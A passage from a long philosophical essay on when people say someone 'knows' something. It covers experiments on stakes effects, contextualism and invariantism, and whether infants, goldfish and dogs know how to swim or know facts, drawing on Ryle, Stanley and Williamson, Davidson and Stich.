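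The two versions differ both in what is at stake and in whether somebody mentions a possible mistake. Researchers who changed only the stakes mostly found little or no effect. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, Rose, Machery and colleagues gave a version of the story to 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries. Among those who understood how much depended on the money, 85% said the man's claim to know was true when little was at stake, and 82% said so when a lot was at stake.

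The questions about the bank are evidence-fixed, meaning that the story specifies what evidence the person has and participants say whether that person knows. Evidence-seeking questions, which ask how much more evidence a person needs in order to know, give a different result. The philosopher Ángel Pinillos described a student, Peter, who is checking an essay, and asked participants how many times Peter has to proofread it before he *knows* that it contains no typos. The median answer was two when errors hardly mattered and five when they mattered a great deal.

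In *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (*Noûs*, 2025), Porter, Barr and colleagues put both evidence-seeking and evidence-fixed questions to 17 populations, including indigenous ones, in 11 countries and 14 languages. Their study was the first to use an evidence-seeking question across cultures. They found a stakes effect with that question and no evidence of one with the evidence-fixed question. They conclude that people's beliefs about when it is appropriate to say that someone knows something differ from their practice when they judge a case.

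This weakens the case for contextualism, because DeRose argues from what ordinary speakers count as knowing, and the evidence-fixed question tests that more directly. The other result may not be about knowledge. As Rose and colleagues report, Buckwalter and Schaffer found that the effect in Pinillos's story remained when they replaced "knows" with "believes", "guesses" or "hopes". They attribute the effect to the words "has to", because Peter has to do more checking when errors matter more, whether he is trying to know, believe, guess or hope.

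But a contextualist doesn't have to tie standards to stakes. Lewis's rule, as stated above, refers only to relevant alternatives, and the findings about stakes don't cast doubt on the effect of Leon's bad experience. The findings are more damaging to subject-sensitive invariantism, because stakes are central to that view. It holds that people with more to lose need better evidence to know something, no matter who is talking about them.

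Participants may also care too little about what happens to a stranger in a story. *Are Knowledge Ascriptions Sensitive to Social Context* suggests that people's "psychological distance" from a story influences whether stakes affect their judgements. In Shurakov's experiments, reported in *The Stakes Effect*, participants imagined saying that they knew the bank would be open and then receiving a phone call. After a call about watering the plants, 7% withdrew the claim, compared with 53% after a call explaining that an important bill was due. When the claim was that their colleague Peter knew, the figures were 11% and 61%, although the bill was still their own. In a follow-up with only people who had chosen to say "I know" in the first place, the figures were 6% and 43%.

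Shurakov regards these results, which are larger than most earlier effects, as a serious challenge to the view that standards never change. But somebody who declines to stand by a claim isn't necessarily saying that it was false. A person who suddenly has a lot to lose may have become less sure, or may not want to be responsible for the consequences. Unlike readers of Hannah's story, readers of Shurakov's weren't asked to assume that the person's confidence stayed the same.

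### Standards of evidence and the test sentences

Jones and Hannah are adults with beliefs and evidence, and the only question is whether their evidence is good enough. Under contextualism in the usual sense, context changes only how strong a believer's position must be. This doesn't cover the case of the father and the manager, who don't disagree about the quality of the goldfish's evidence. Blome-Tillmann likewise defines contextualism as the view that the content of "know" varies "in a distinctly epistemic way".

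The gardener's remarks go against what a standards-based account predicts. When his neighbour is worrying about a warm spell in winter, a possibility that is hard to rule out and so raises the standard for knowing, he says that the tree knows when spring has come. In the evening he denies it, although his son hasn't mentioned any way the tree could be wrong and nobody has raised the standard.

Lowering the standard for knowledge does little to support the claim that a tree knows spring has come. Lewis took a person's evidence to consist of perceptual experiences and memories. If a tree has neither, it has no evidence and can't rule out any alternative. Lewis's rule would then credit it with this knowledge only in a conversation where no alternatives are relevant, and in that conversation the rule would credit a garden wall with the same knowledge.

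We could broaden "evidence" to include any state inside the tree that would have been different in winter. The gardener's "yes" could then be true, but to make his evening "no" true as well, we would have to narrow the word again. Neta defends a form of contextualism close to this, in which the conversation can determine which of a person's mental states count as evidence at all, so a sceptic succeeds by disqualifying some of them. Extending the idea from a person's experiences to the chemistry of a bud would be a large step, and we would have to concede that the kind of state that counts is what varies in the tree's case.

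The way speakers explain themselves also suggests this. McKenna (2015), in *Epistemic Contextualism Defended*, imagines a man who claims to know that a bank is open on Saturdays. When challenged to produce more evidence, he replies that he didn't mean he knew with absolute certainty, only "by any reasonable standard". The gardener would tell his son he meant only that the tree responds to the season, hardly that it knows about spring by any reasonable standard. The father at the pond would say he meant that the fish can do it.

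Differing standards explain the chatbot case better. When two colleagues are trying the program out, usually naming the right capital may be good enough. When one of them is checking a reference book, a single error matters, and the trainee's reliance on the program brings possible errors to mind. But the colleague denies that the chatbot knows the capitals because it only puts likely words together. We could test what this objection means if someone checked all the program's answers against an atlas and found no mistakes. If the colleague then agreed that it knew the capitals, the doubt was about reliability, and if not, it was about what kind of thing the program is.

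When there is an unfenced pool nearby, the mother says "no" because she has a stricter standard for swimming. She isn't asking for better evidence from the baby, so the case only looks like a stakes effect.

### What people use "know" for

The British philosopher Edward Craig suggested asking what use people have for a concept of knowledge before asking what the concept contains. His answer, in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), starts from the fact that nobody can find out everything at first hand. People need to pick out others who can tell them what they want to know, and Craig's hypothesis is that they call such people knowers. McKenna, in *‘Knowledge’ ascriptions, social roles and semantics*, sets out what makes someone a good informant about p for a small group. Such a person:

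- tells the truth about p, which includes believing it;
- is as likely to be right as the group's purposes require;
- is someone the group can recognise as likely enough to be right;
- is available to the group.

A lookout meets all four conditions if he has sharp eyes and a good record, can shout loudly enough for the others to hear, and truthfully reports that the enemy is coming.

The condition about the group's purposes seems to favour contextualism. McKenna describes someone with good but inconclusive evidence that a friend, Isla, was at a party. This person would say so over lunch but not in a police statement. However, Craig thought that the concept had developed further. People share their judgements about who knows what with strangers who have different needs, so they come to want informants who are reliable enough for the whole community. The last two conditions then drop out, and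 the standard no longer depends on one group's purposes. This seems closer to invariantism. McKenna replies that some judgements are never passed on to strangers. A couple deciding in the car whether to queue at the bank are judging only for themselves, so they can use whatever standard suits their situation.

"Know" also helps people to predict what others will do. In the first of two experiments in *Knowledge Attributions and Behavioral Predictions*, Turri had 403 people read about Laurie, who is following a man called Josh. In one version, she has either a clear or a blocked view as he slips into an apartment. Her partner then phones to ask where Josh is. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether Laurie would name the right apartment, whether she thought he was there and whether she knew it. With the other ratings held constant, each extra point for "knows" went with an increase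 of 0.53 in the prediction, compared with 0.36 for "thinks".

This doesn't separate the two uses of "know", because participants had to predict whether Laurie would give correct information. Turri's other experiment separates them better. People read, for instance, that a driver "knows" or "thinks" that her destination is to the south, and then judged as fast as they could whether she would turn south. The 72 people in the analysis answered 57 milliseconds sooner after "knows" (915 against 972 milliseconds). Part of the gap may arise because "thinks" takes longer to interpret, as Dudley and Vogel suggest about similar results. Together, the experiments make it plausible that people use "know" to predict actions, although all the characters were human.

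A goldfish is useless as an informant because it can't tell anyone where the food is or how to swim. But saying that it knows where the food is lets its owner predict that it will gather at that end of the pond at feeding time. The father at the pond is predicting that the fish won't drown. The manager needs someone who can teach swimming, which is close to wanting an informant. Their purposes explain the two answers better than standards of evidence do.

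The chatbot can answer questions, and it may be a good enough informant for somebody settling a bet but not for somebody editing a reference book, as Craig's condition about likelihood implies. The tree doesn't tell anyone anything, although its open buds may be a good sign of spring. When the gardener reassures his neighbour, he is predicting that the tree won't flower yet. His son wants to know whether the tree has been waiting for spring. Neither Craig's use of "know" nor Turri's fits that question, because the son isn't looking for a source of information or a prediction.

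The fact that speakers use "know" for different purposes doesn't show that its content changes with those purposes. McKenna gives the example of a referee who writes only that Smith has good handwriting, to keep Smith from getting the job. The remark's purpose has little to do with what the words mean. McKenna nevertheless thinks that a word's long-standing use helps fix its meaning, and this may be true of "know". The idea would be hard to apply to the fish, because people have long used "know" both to choose informants and to predict what animals will do.

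### True or merely appropriate

Invariantists can accept that speakers' purposes affect what they say and still deny that these purposes affect what is true. In an example by the contextualist Stewart Cohen, Mary and John overhear a passenger, Smith, say he knows from his itinerary that their flight stops in Chicago. Mary and John have an important meeting there, worry about a misprint and agree that Smith doesn't really know. An invariantist may reply that Smith does know, but that if Mary said so, she would wrongly suggest that his evidence was good enough to settle their worry. On this view, "He doesn't know" is false but sounds true because it conveys something true and useful, that they should check with the airline.

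Schaffer and Knobe doubt that misleading suggestions can explain their results. If Ben says that Carl is in Mexico, he suggests that he has evidence. If Carl is in fact there, someone who learns that Ben was guessing will think less of Ben but won't disagree with what he said. A misleading suggestion makes people reluctant to say a sentence, whereas participants in the experiments disagreed with the sentence.

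Speakers can also normally cancel a mere suggestion. A teacher can say, "Some of the students passed. In fact, all of them did." But Schaffer and Knobe find it hard to make sense of "Mary knows that Peter stole the rubies, but I don't mean to suggest that she can rule out his having stolen something else," where the second half seems to take back the first.

By this test, the invariantist's reply works much better for the fish than for Mary. The manager could have said that the fish knows how to swim but can't teach, and it is just as ordinary to say "The chatbot knows the capitals, but don't cite it." Speakers can cancel these suggestions without taking anything back. The invariantist still has to explain why the manager flatly denied that the fish knows how to swim, but people do sometimes deny a truth to make a point about what is useful to them.

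An invariantist who thinks that fish know nothing can likewise say that the father's remark was false but appropriate, since it quickly told a child that the fish would be fine. An invariantist as generous as Azzouni would say the reverse. The two could agree on everything the fish does and on what each speaker wanted to get across. To settle which remark was true, they would also need to agree on what, if anything, knowing how to swim requires beyond swimming well.

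## Whether infants and fish know how to swim

Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what knowing how to do something requires beyond doing it. They often use babies and animals as examples, but usually discuss them in only half a sentence. Their arguments are easier to judge once we know what babies and very young swimming animals do in water, and how much of it they had to learn.

### Babies in the water

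Myrtle McGraw's *Swimming Behavior of the Human Infant* (1939) is the usual starting point. McGraw, an American psychologist, filmed infants of different ages in water and distinguished three phases in their swimming behavior.

In the first weeks of life, the movements are rhythmic. Lancaster University's *Newborn swimming* reproduces sequences from the films in which babies make strokes like the front crawl when face down and like the back crawl when face up. This pattern fades, and between about three months and a year the movements are disorganised. McGraw attributed the change to "cortical inhibition", meaning that the outer layer of the brain suppresses the reflex before that layer can direct deliberate movement in its place. In the second year, a child who goes into the water regularly starts to swim on purpose.

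Infants in the disorganised phase learn quickly, although McGraw's explanation implies that they should learn slowly. McGraw had trained one infant through those months a few years earlier, and that infant learned fast. Practice quickly organises the movements of other infants too. Age matters more for turning round in the water and reaching for the wall of the pool, which infants of 16 months and older learn faster than younger ones.

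Babies also hold their breath when they go underwater, but this is another reflex. Wennergren, a Swedish paediatrician who studied 36 infants at swimming classes, explains in Popular Science's *Born To Swim?* that the same reflex keeps milk out of their lungs.

The mother's baby was five months old when she said that babies already know how to swim. By that age, babies have lost the regular strokes they made as newborns and are usually months away from making deliberate ones, so her claim fits them especially poorly. Even a newborn's strokes don't bring its face up to breathe.

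### Tadpoles that had never moved

Fish and tadpoles swim well very early in life, but watching them doesn't show whether they needed practice, because an embryo that twitches in its egg may be practising. In 1904, the American biologist Ross Harrison prevented such practice by keeping amphibian embryos in an anaesthetic solution from before they first moved.

Leonard Carmichael, an American psychologist, repeated the experiment at Princeton in the 1920s with frog tadpoles and salamander larvae. He kept one group in chloretone, an anaesthetic that let their bodies grow normally but stopped all movement and presumably most sensation, while an undrugged control group moved about freely. When he removed the drug, the animals that had never moved swam as vigorously and with as much coordination as the others, as Pfaffmann reports in *Leonard Carmichael* (1980). Most American psychologists at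 the time, including Carmichael, believed that organised behaviour came from the environment and not from heredity. He later wrote that the results "surprised me and almost shocked me". His papers on the experiments still stressed how hard it is to separate heredity from environment.

Haverkamp (1986), in *Anatomical and Physiological Development of the Xenopus Embryonic Motor System*, ruled out the possibility that the nerves of African clawed frog embryos were producing the swimming pattern while the muscles lay still. Haverkamp kept embryos in the anaesthetic chloretone until about the time of hatching, roughly two days after fertilisation. At about three-quarters of the concentration used to raise them, the drug silenced the nerves that drive the swimming muscles, and even injuring the tissue produced no response. Two hours after the embryos came out of the drug, the same nerves were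 firing in the normal pattern, with bursts on the left and right about half a cycle apart. Haverkamp and a colleague had also found that such animals at first swim more slowly and less far than normal ones, but with normal form, and that the difference soon disappears.

The swimming rhythm comes from a circuit of nerve cells that can work without most of the body. *A behaviorally related developmental switch in nitrergic modulation of locomotor rhythmogenesis* reports that the brain stem and spinal cord of older tadpoles kept producing bouts of this rhythm after researchers removed them from the body. Younger tadpoles swim before they have a mouth or a gut. *The early development and physiology of Xenopus laevis tadpole lateral line system* explains that experimenters consider tadpoles insentient at this stage and do much of their work on them without anaesthetic.

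Sea-squirt larvae, which resemble tadpoles, are a more extreme case. For *A glycine receptor is involved in the organization of swimming movements*, researchers cut off the larvae's heads. The headless larvae lay still until the researchers added glutamate, a substance that excites nerve cells. Their tails then beat with the same left-right timing as those of intact larvae.

None of these animals is a fish, although fish also swim by bending the body to alternate sides. The experiments concern only the basic rhythm of swimming. A goldfish that holds its place in a current or turns towards food is also steering, and steering may improve with practice even if the rhythm doesn't need any.

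### Ryle's clock and seal

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the distinction between know-how and propositional knowledge famous in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued against the idea that people act intelligently by first considering some truth about what to do and then acting on it. People can also consider a truth well or badly. If considering it well required first considering another truth about how to do so, and so on without end, no intelligent action could ever begin. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different from knowing truths about it.

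Ryle didn't think that every ability is know-how, though. A good clock keeps time and a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, but we credit the clockmaker and the trainer with intelligence, not the clock or the seal. In his view, an intelligent performer has to apply standards, not just meet them. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark watches each step, corrects slips and is ready to try something else. Drill produces the same performance each time, while a skilled performer keeps learning from each attempt.

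Many later philosophers have nevertheless thought Ryle held the view that know-how is just ability. Waights Hickman argues in *Practical Knowledge and Linguistic Competence* that they misread Ryle, and that he was describing a practical grasp of rules and methods. Someone with this grasp, in Ryle's words, knows them "in the executive way of being able to apply them".

Ryle's account is therefore hard to use in support of the claim that fish know how to swim. A tadpole just out of the anaesthetic chloretone swims correctly without ever having corrected its movements. It is even more like Ryle's clock than the seal is, because the seal had to learn its tricks.

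### Learning to swim as learning a fact

According to Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, people who learn how to swim learn some facts about swimming, and their knowledge of those facts is what gives them know-how. The book develops a 2001 paper, *Knowing How*, that Stanley wrote with the British philosopher Timothy Williamson. Applied to swimming, their form of intellectualism comes to this:

A person knows how to swim if and only if there is a way of swimming that they know is a way for them to swim, and that they think of in a practical way.

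A learner whose instructor merely points at another swimmer doesn't meet the condition about practical thinking, because the learner thinks of the way of swimming only as what the man over there is doing. Similarly, a man who sees a burning coat in a mirror won't beat out the flames until he realises the coat is his. Stanley adds that descriptions can't supply some of these ways of thinking, so reading a book isn't always enough.

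The main evidence for the theory is that "know how to swim" has the same grammatical form as "know when to swim", which reports knowledge of a fact. Stanley also rejects Ryle's view that people must consider a fact before they can use it. A woman who knows that the pool is shallow at one end doesn't have to consider this before she decides not to dive there.

Cases of luck are a problem for the theory that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. Gettier's Smith didn't know about the ten coins, because he was right only by luck. Suppose a practical joker tries to teach someone a useless stroke but describes a good one by mistake. The pupil practises it and crosses the pool. It seems the pupil knows how to swim, although the instructions were right only by luck. Waights Hickman reports that Ted Poston and Yuri Cath, among others, have argued from such cases that know-how differs from ordinary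 propositional knowledge. Waights Hickman, an intellectualist, replies that we credit people with know-how for what it enables them to achieve, however they came by it. This is a reasonable account of why we credit people with know-how, but it means that know-how is at least an unusual kind of factual knowledge.

### The argument from animals

Opponents of intellectualism can also appeal to animals:

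1. Fish know how to swim.
2. Fish grasp no propositions about swimming.
3. Nothing can know a proposition without grasping it.
4. Therefore, knowing how to swim is not always a kind of propositional knowledge.

Intellectualism is the claim that all know-how is knowledge of propositions, so a single fish that knew how to swim without grasping any proposition would refute it. Few philosophers would dispute that knowing a proposition involves grasping it, so the argument depends on whether fish know how to swim and whether they can grasp propositions.

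An intellectualist can say that fish are able to swim but don't know how to. Stanley and Williamson's theory concerns things that people do intentionally, and a goldfish may not swim intentionally. Schwarz's *Knowing How, Savoir Faire, and Wissen Wie*, a 2004 blog post to which Stanley replied several times, discusses the similar case of Paul, evidently a baby, who is able to suck. It is natural to say that Paul doesn't know how to suck, and according to Schwarz, Stanley and Williamson accept this.

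Schwarz then argues against them that if Paul can have an ability without the matching know-how, perhaps people can have the ability to swim, ride a bicycle or play the piano without it too. Intellectualism might then be true of the words "know how" but explain little about how anyone swims. Stanley answers that exercising an ability in an intentional action always involves know-how. Schwarz asks for an argument for this. Without one, the intellectualist can't distinguish the swimmer from the baby just by pointing out that the swimmer acts intentionally.

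The claim that fish grasp no propositions about swimming can also be challenged. Stanley and Williamson point out that people say animals know facts as readily as they say animals know how to do things. The father at the pond would agree that the goldfish knows where its food is. Someone who relies on what people ordinarily say to show that fish know how to swim can't then ignore it when people say that fish know facts.

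This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks fish know no facts, but the location of the food isn't a fact about swimming. On Stanley and Williamson's account, a goldfish that knows how to swim must know that some way of moving is a way for it to swim, and the father has never said anything like that.

They could reply that grasping a proposition requires very little. Waights Hickman stresses that people with know-how can rarely put it into words and may lack the concepts to do so. The goldfish also meets Stalnaker's broad definition, on which knowledge is information that can guide action. But if thinking of a stroke "in a practical way" means only having a circuit that produces it, then a tadpole without a gut can do it, and perhaps a headless sea-squirt larva can too. Saying that a fish knows a fact about its stroke would then mean only that it can swim. If practical thinking requires more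 than the circuit, we still have to ask whether the fish is capable of it.

### A jump nobody can land

Being able to do something does not always go together with knowing how to do it. The father at the pond would probably defend his remark by saying that the goldfish can obviously swim, but this assumes that anything that can swim knows how to.

Bengson and Moffett (2007), in *Know-how and concept possession*, consider the Olympic figure skater Irina Slutskaya and the quintuple salchow, a jump with five turns in the air that, as far as they knew, no skater had landed. It makes sense to say that Slutskaya knows how to do the jump but is unable to do it, but not that she knows how to add but is unable to add. The two remarks have the same grammar, so it is puzzling that know-how seems to imply ability for adding but not for the jump.

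They defend both judgements. If Irina didn't know how to do a jump until she could do it, they ask, what would she be practising? It also makes sense to say that Irina not only knows how to do the jump but can actually do it, whereas it sounds redundant to say that someone not only knows how to add but can actually add. Hornsby gives a simpler example of know-how without ability in *Knowledge and Abilities in Action*. A woman knows how to do fifty press-ups in a row, because she knows how to do one and then another and can count to fifty, but she always runs out of strength before she finishes.

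To test the claim about adding, Bengson and Moffett imagine that Irina has a brain disorder that makes her subtract whenever she tries to add, so that seven and five give her two. She can state what adding is. If she sometimes adds correctly and goes wrong only when she forms her answer, she is able to add. If she never adds correctly, they think it wrong to say that she knows how to add.

Bengson and Moffett look to the activities themselves to explain why "know how" sometimes requires ability and sometimes doesn't. They reject the view that the phrase is ambiguous, with one sense that requires ability and another that doesn't. There is good reason to agree with them, because if "know how" had a sense that doesn't require ability, listeners could use it to make sense of "She knows how to add but is unable to", and they can't.

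Their own explanation is that know-how requires a reasonable mastery of the concepts involved. Nobody masters the concept of addition without being able to add, but a skater can understand very well what a quintuple salchow is without being able to land one. Swimming is more like the jump, so a coach who has lost the use of her limbs still knows how to swim.

Bengson and Moffett also argue that know-how in general is a kind of understanding, and that a misunderstanding can destroy it even in someone who has the ability. A skater might be wrong about which edge to take off from, but through some quirk of her nerves her legs do the right thing every time. She can do the jump, but it would be odd to say that she knows how. A goldfish has no mistaken ideas about its stroke, but it apparently has no understanding of it either.

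Hornsby also separates know-how from ability, but denies that know-how is always propositional. People turn on a light by flipping a switch and flip the switch by moving a finger. If every step required knowing some further means, nobody could do anything, so there must be things that people are "simply able to do". Walking is one of them, because a walker doesn't have to work out that it is time to lift the right leg. For a goldfish, swimming is surely another, so the manager is right to say that the fish "just swims".

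### *Kann schwimmen* and *sait nager*

The ambiguity that Bengson and Moffett reject has more support in other languages than in English. The philosopher Ian Rumfitt argues that English uses "know how" where French has two different constructions. One is *savoir* followed directly by a verb, as in *Pierre sait nager* ("Pierre knows how to swim"), and the other is *savoir comment*, which introduces a question. Rumfitt thinks only *savoir comment* reports knowledge of a fact.

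Schwarz adds evidence from German. The natural translation of *Pierre sait nager* is *Pierre kann schwimmen*, literally "Pierre can swim". *Pierre weiss wie man schwimmt*, which uses the German verb for knowing facts, sounds awkward. When Schwarz searched Google in 2004, "Er kann schwimmen" had 82 hits and "Er weiss wie man schwimmt" had none. However, German speakers do use *weiss wie* for knowing how to get to the nearest place that sells beer.

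Stanley replied that German grammar is responsible. German doesn't allow an infinitive after a question word, so it has no direct equivalent of "knows how to swim". *Weiss wie man schwimmt* means "knows how one swims", which is awkward in English too and means something different. *Kann* isn't an exact translation either. A piano teacher who has lost her arms still knows how to play the piano, but a German speaker wouldn't say that she *kann* play it.

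Schwarz concedes that the pianist is a difficult case but has a good answer to the point about grammar. German speakers could say *er weiss, wie er Klavier spielen kann* ("he knows how he can play the piano"), which is grammatical and close to what Stanley and Williamson take "he knows how to play the piano" to mean. But they hardly ever say it. They say *er kann Klavier spielen* ("he can play the piano") instead. If the English sentence reported knowledge of a fact, it would be strange for German speakers to use the obvious way of reporting that knowledge so rarely.

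French gives less support to either side. *Il sait nager, mais il ne peut pas* ("he knows how to swim, but he can't") is a normal thing to say about a man with his arm in plaster, so *sait nager* doesn't just report what someone can do at the moment. *Sait* is also the verb for knowing facts, but no question word follows it here, and Stanley admitted that extending the theory to French would mean showing that *sait nager* contains a hidden question.

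In German, the opening premise of the argument from animals becomes *Fische können schwimmen* ("fish can swim"), which nobody denies, and the conclusion is that being able to swim isn't always knowledge of a fact. Stanley accepts that too, because people have all sorts of abilities. So the argument counts against intellectualism only if the English premise means more than the German one. It still supports what Schwarz takes to be Ryle's main point, that having an ability doesn't require knowing truths about how to exercise it.

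### Breathing and digesting

Hardly anyone would say that a healthy adult knows how to digest her lunch, and Stanley and Williamson point out in their reply to Ryle that she digests it without knowing how to. A sleeper also breathes without any know-how, but a singer has to learn how to breathe, and so does a swimmer, who breathes out under water and in at the surface. Unlike a sleeper, the singer and the swimmer can alter their breathing on purpose.

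Babies and animals also differ in how much they control what they do in water. A five-month-old holds its breath because water has touched its face, while an older child takes a breath because she is about to duck under. Young tadpoles rarely swim without a stimulus, such as a pulse of electric current on the skin of the tail, but older ones start on their own. A goldfish starts, stops, turns and changes speed to reach its food, so its swimming is much less like digestion than a young tadpole's is.

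Having learned to do something seems to matter less. If a woman woke from an operation with a perfect front crawl, nobody would say she didn't know how to swim just because she had never taken lessons. Animals can also have a good deal of control without having learned it. In later work that Pfaffmann describes, Carmichael touched guinea pig fetuses on the lip shortly before birth. A fetus would first curl its lip. If the touch continued, it brushed the spot with a forepaw, then turned its head sharply, and finally struggled with all four limbs. Carmichael thought this behaviour was as purposeful as any that doesn't involve language, and that it resulted from growth alone. Ryle's demand, in any case, concerns whether the performer can still improve, not how the ability was acquired.

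The possibility of error is more revealing. A stomach can fail to digest something but can't be mistaken about how to digest, whereas a beginner who kicks from the knees is mistaken about how to swim, and an instructor can correct her. When a goldfish with a diseased swim bladder floats upside down, its owner thinks it is ill, not that it has the wrong idea about swimming. Goldfish do make mistakes, such as overshooting a pellet of food. But the mistake seems to be about where the pellet is, so if it is a sign of knowledge, the knowledge is about the fish's surroundings and not about its stroke.

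The accounts give the same verdict on an untrained baby but not on the goldfish:

| Account | What knowing how to swim takes | Untrained baby | Goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how as ability, as the philosopher Alva Noë holds | Being able to swim | No | Yes |
| Ryle | Correcting and improving one's own swimming | No | Only as far as it does this |
| Stanley and Williamson | Knowing, in a practical way, that something is a way for one to swim | No | Yes if practical thinking needs no concepts, otherwise no |
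| Bengson and Moffett | Understanding how to swim | No | Probably not |

The mother at the swimming class can be right only if "swim" means making the strokes, whether or not they get the baby anywhere.

The goldfish clearly has a controlled ability, so the father is right if that is all know-how requires. If know-how also requires understanding, the manager is right, since the fish shows no sign of having any idea of how to swim. The fish is a weak counterexample to intellectualism because it most clearly knows how to swim when "knows how to" means little more than "can", and intellectualists don't claim that every ability is knowledge of a fact. It is a bigger problem for Stanley's further claim that our capacity to learn and retain facts explains our skilled action. If a goldfish can steer round a pond without knowing any facts about its stroke, some of what a human swimmer does may not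 depend on such facts either.

A two-year-old who has had a summer of lessons qualifies as knowing how to swim on every account. She can swim a few metres, takes a breath before she goes under, and turns back to the wall when she drifts too far. If she tries a new kick and sinks, she goes back to the old one. She couldn't, however, explain a stroke to anybody.

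## Whether dogs and other animals know facts without believing them

When a goldfish waits at the feeding end of the pond, its owner says that it knows where its food is. She is crediting the fish with knowledge of a fact, and people say similar things about dogs, cats and birds every day. A short argument implies that they are always wrong:

1. Nobody can know something without believing it.
2. Nothing can have beliefs without having a language.
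3. Dogs, cats and fish have no language.
4. Therefore, dogs, cats and fish know no facts.

The claim that knowing involves believing comes from the traditional analysis of knowledge, and most epistemologists accept it. Few people think that dogs have a language. Anyone who wants to defend the claim that a dog or a goldfish knows something must therefore show either that animals can have beliefs without language or that they can know things without believing them.

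### Barking up the wrong tree

The philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story to show that a dog can have beliefs. A dog is chasing the neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, so it rears up against the oak and barks into the branches. People watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would almost certainly be right.

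Malcolm's dog is mistaken about where the cat is, so it doesn't know. But if the cat had gone up the oak, the people at the window would have said just as readily that the dog knew it was there.

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, used the same story to argue that dogs have no beliefs. In *Racionalne životinje* (a Bosnian translation of the 1982 article "Rational Animals"), he points out that the oak might also be the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Does it think that the cat went up the same tree as last time? Such questions have answers when we ask them about a person. A neighbour who thinks the maple is older can tell us that she believes the cat is in the oak but not that it is in the oldest tree. It is hard to think of anything a dog could do that would reveal such a difference.

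Davidson argues that even if we say only that the dog has a belief about that tree, and leave open how it thinks of the tree, it must still think of the tree in some way. To think of it as a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs, for instance that trees grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and can burn. He doesn't think there is a fixed list, but he holds that without a good number of such beliefs, nothing makes the dog's belief a belief about a tree.

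The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* reports the objection that, if beliefs depend on background beliefs in this way, no two people could have beliefs about the same thing, since no two people share all their background beliefs. Davidson requires only that a believer have enough of them. But then we need to know how many are enough, and a dog that chases cats may well have a few beliefs about trees, such as that trees stay where they are and cats climb them. Davidson took the need for background beliefs to cast doubt on thought without language, but not to rule it out.

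Davidson's main argument is that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, and can have that concept only if it has a language. He supports the first claim with the example of a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. Davidson says that the man can be surprised only if he realises that his belief was false, and he can't realise this without some idea of what a belief is.

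For the second step, Davidson argues that a creature can get the idea of a mistaken belief only by comparing its own responses to the world with another creature's, which he calls triangulation. *Donald Davidson*, a set of teaching notes from Florida State University, illustrates this with two monkeys that scream and climb a tree whenever they see a lion. In poor evening light, one of them reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle, and the other can see that the reaction doesn't fit. A monkey living alone could make the same mistake and suffer for it, but could never think of it as a mistake. Davidson thinks only creatures that can interpret each other's speech can make the comparison properly.

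If Davidson is right, babies have no beliefs either. He opens the article by saying that neither a week-old infant nor a snail is a rational creature, although the infant will probably become one. On his view, a father who says his ten-month-old knows where the biscuits are is as wrong as the goldfish's owner.

Critics have mostly attacked Davidson's claim that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Carruthers explains surprise without that concept. Suppose a dog is barking at the oak when the cat hisses from the maple. Something in the dog's brain registers that "the cat is in the oak" conflicts with "the cat is in the maple", and this makes the dog alert, widens its eyes and turns its head. The dog doesn't have to think about its own earlier belief. This is a better account of surprise than Davidson's,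 because any animal that acts on stored information needs a way to notice when the information is out of date, whether or not it can think about its own mind.

Davidson's step from the concept of belief to language is doubtful too. Robert Lurz argues that people attribute beliefs to dogs just by watching them, so Davidson's argument doesn't rule out one animal doing the same with another. Adina Roskies attacks the whole argument in *Davidson on believers*. In the section *Davidson's Master Argument*, she adds that triangulation requires only a modest concept of belief, not a robust one. The monkey that sees the lion may need only some sense that its companion is reacting to the wrong thing.

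Davidson's warning that an explanation in terms of beliefs can be useful without being true is harder to dismiss. He accepts that we explain and predict what dogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, and that we often have no better way. But someone who had never heard of heat-seeking missiles might also have no better explanation of one than that it wanted to destroy the plane and believed it was heading the right way, and they would be wrong. Davidson concedes that dogs behave much more like people than missiles do. We also know that the missile explanation works because the engineers had the desire and built the missile to carry it out, whereas nothing comparable explains the dog's search for the cat without giving the dog its own beliefs and desires.

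### What Fido believes about the bone

A person who is sure that dogs have beliefs may still be unable to say what those beliefs are. In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, the philosopher Stich (1979) describes a dog called Fido, who sees his master bury a bone in the back yard, then goes outside and digs at that spot. It seems obvious that Fido wants the bone and believes it is there. We explain people's behavior in the same way, as when a man sees his wife put beer in the fridge and goes to the fridge when he gets thirsty a few hours later. Humans and dogs are closely related, so it would be strange if this kind of explanation were true of the man and false of Fido.

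But it isn't clear that Fido believes there is a *bone* in the yard. He has no idea where bones come from or what they do inside a body. He wouldn't show any interest in the collar bone of a blue whale. A plastic bone covered in flavoured soya would fool him, and nobody could explain to him how it differs from a real one. Stich says that we wouldn't credit a human with beliefs about bones if they were as ignorant about them as Fido is.

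The philosopher David Armstrong thought that we can't say exactly what a dog believes only because we don't know enough yet, and that animal psychologists might fill this gap after generations of work. Stich replies by imagining that they have finished and have a complete list of the shapes, textures and molecules that make Fido react as he does to bones. We still couldn't say that Fido believes there is an object in front of him with those molecules, because only someone who knew some chemistry could believe that. To say what somebody believes, we have to find a sentence of our own that fits the belief, and Stich thinks we can do this only for those whose other beliefs are largely like ours.

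Stich argues that our ordinary concept of belief doesn't settle whether dogs have beliefs. We expect a belief to combine with desires and perceptions to produce action, and we expect to be able to say what it is about. Fido's states meet the first expectation but not the second. Stich borrows his young son's answer: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." Requiring that we be able to state every belief would have absurd results for people too, since a scientist in the distant future would have no beliefs about the theory she was explaining if nobody today could follow it.

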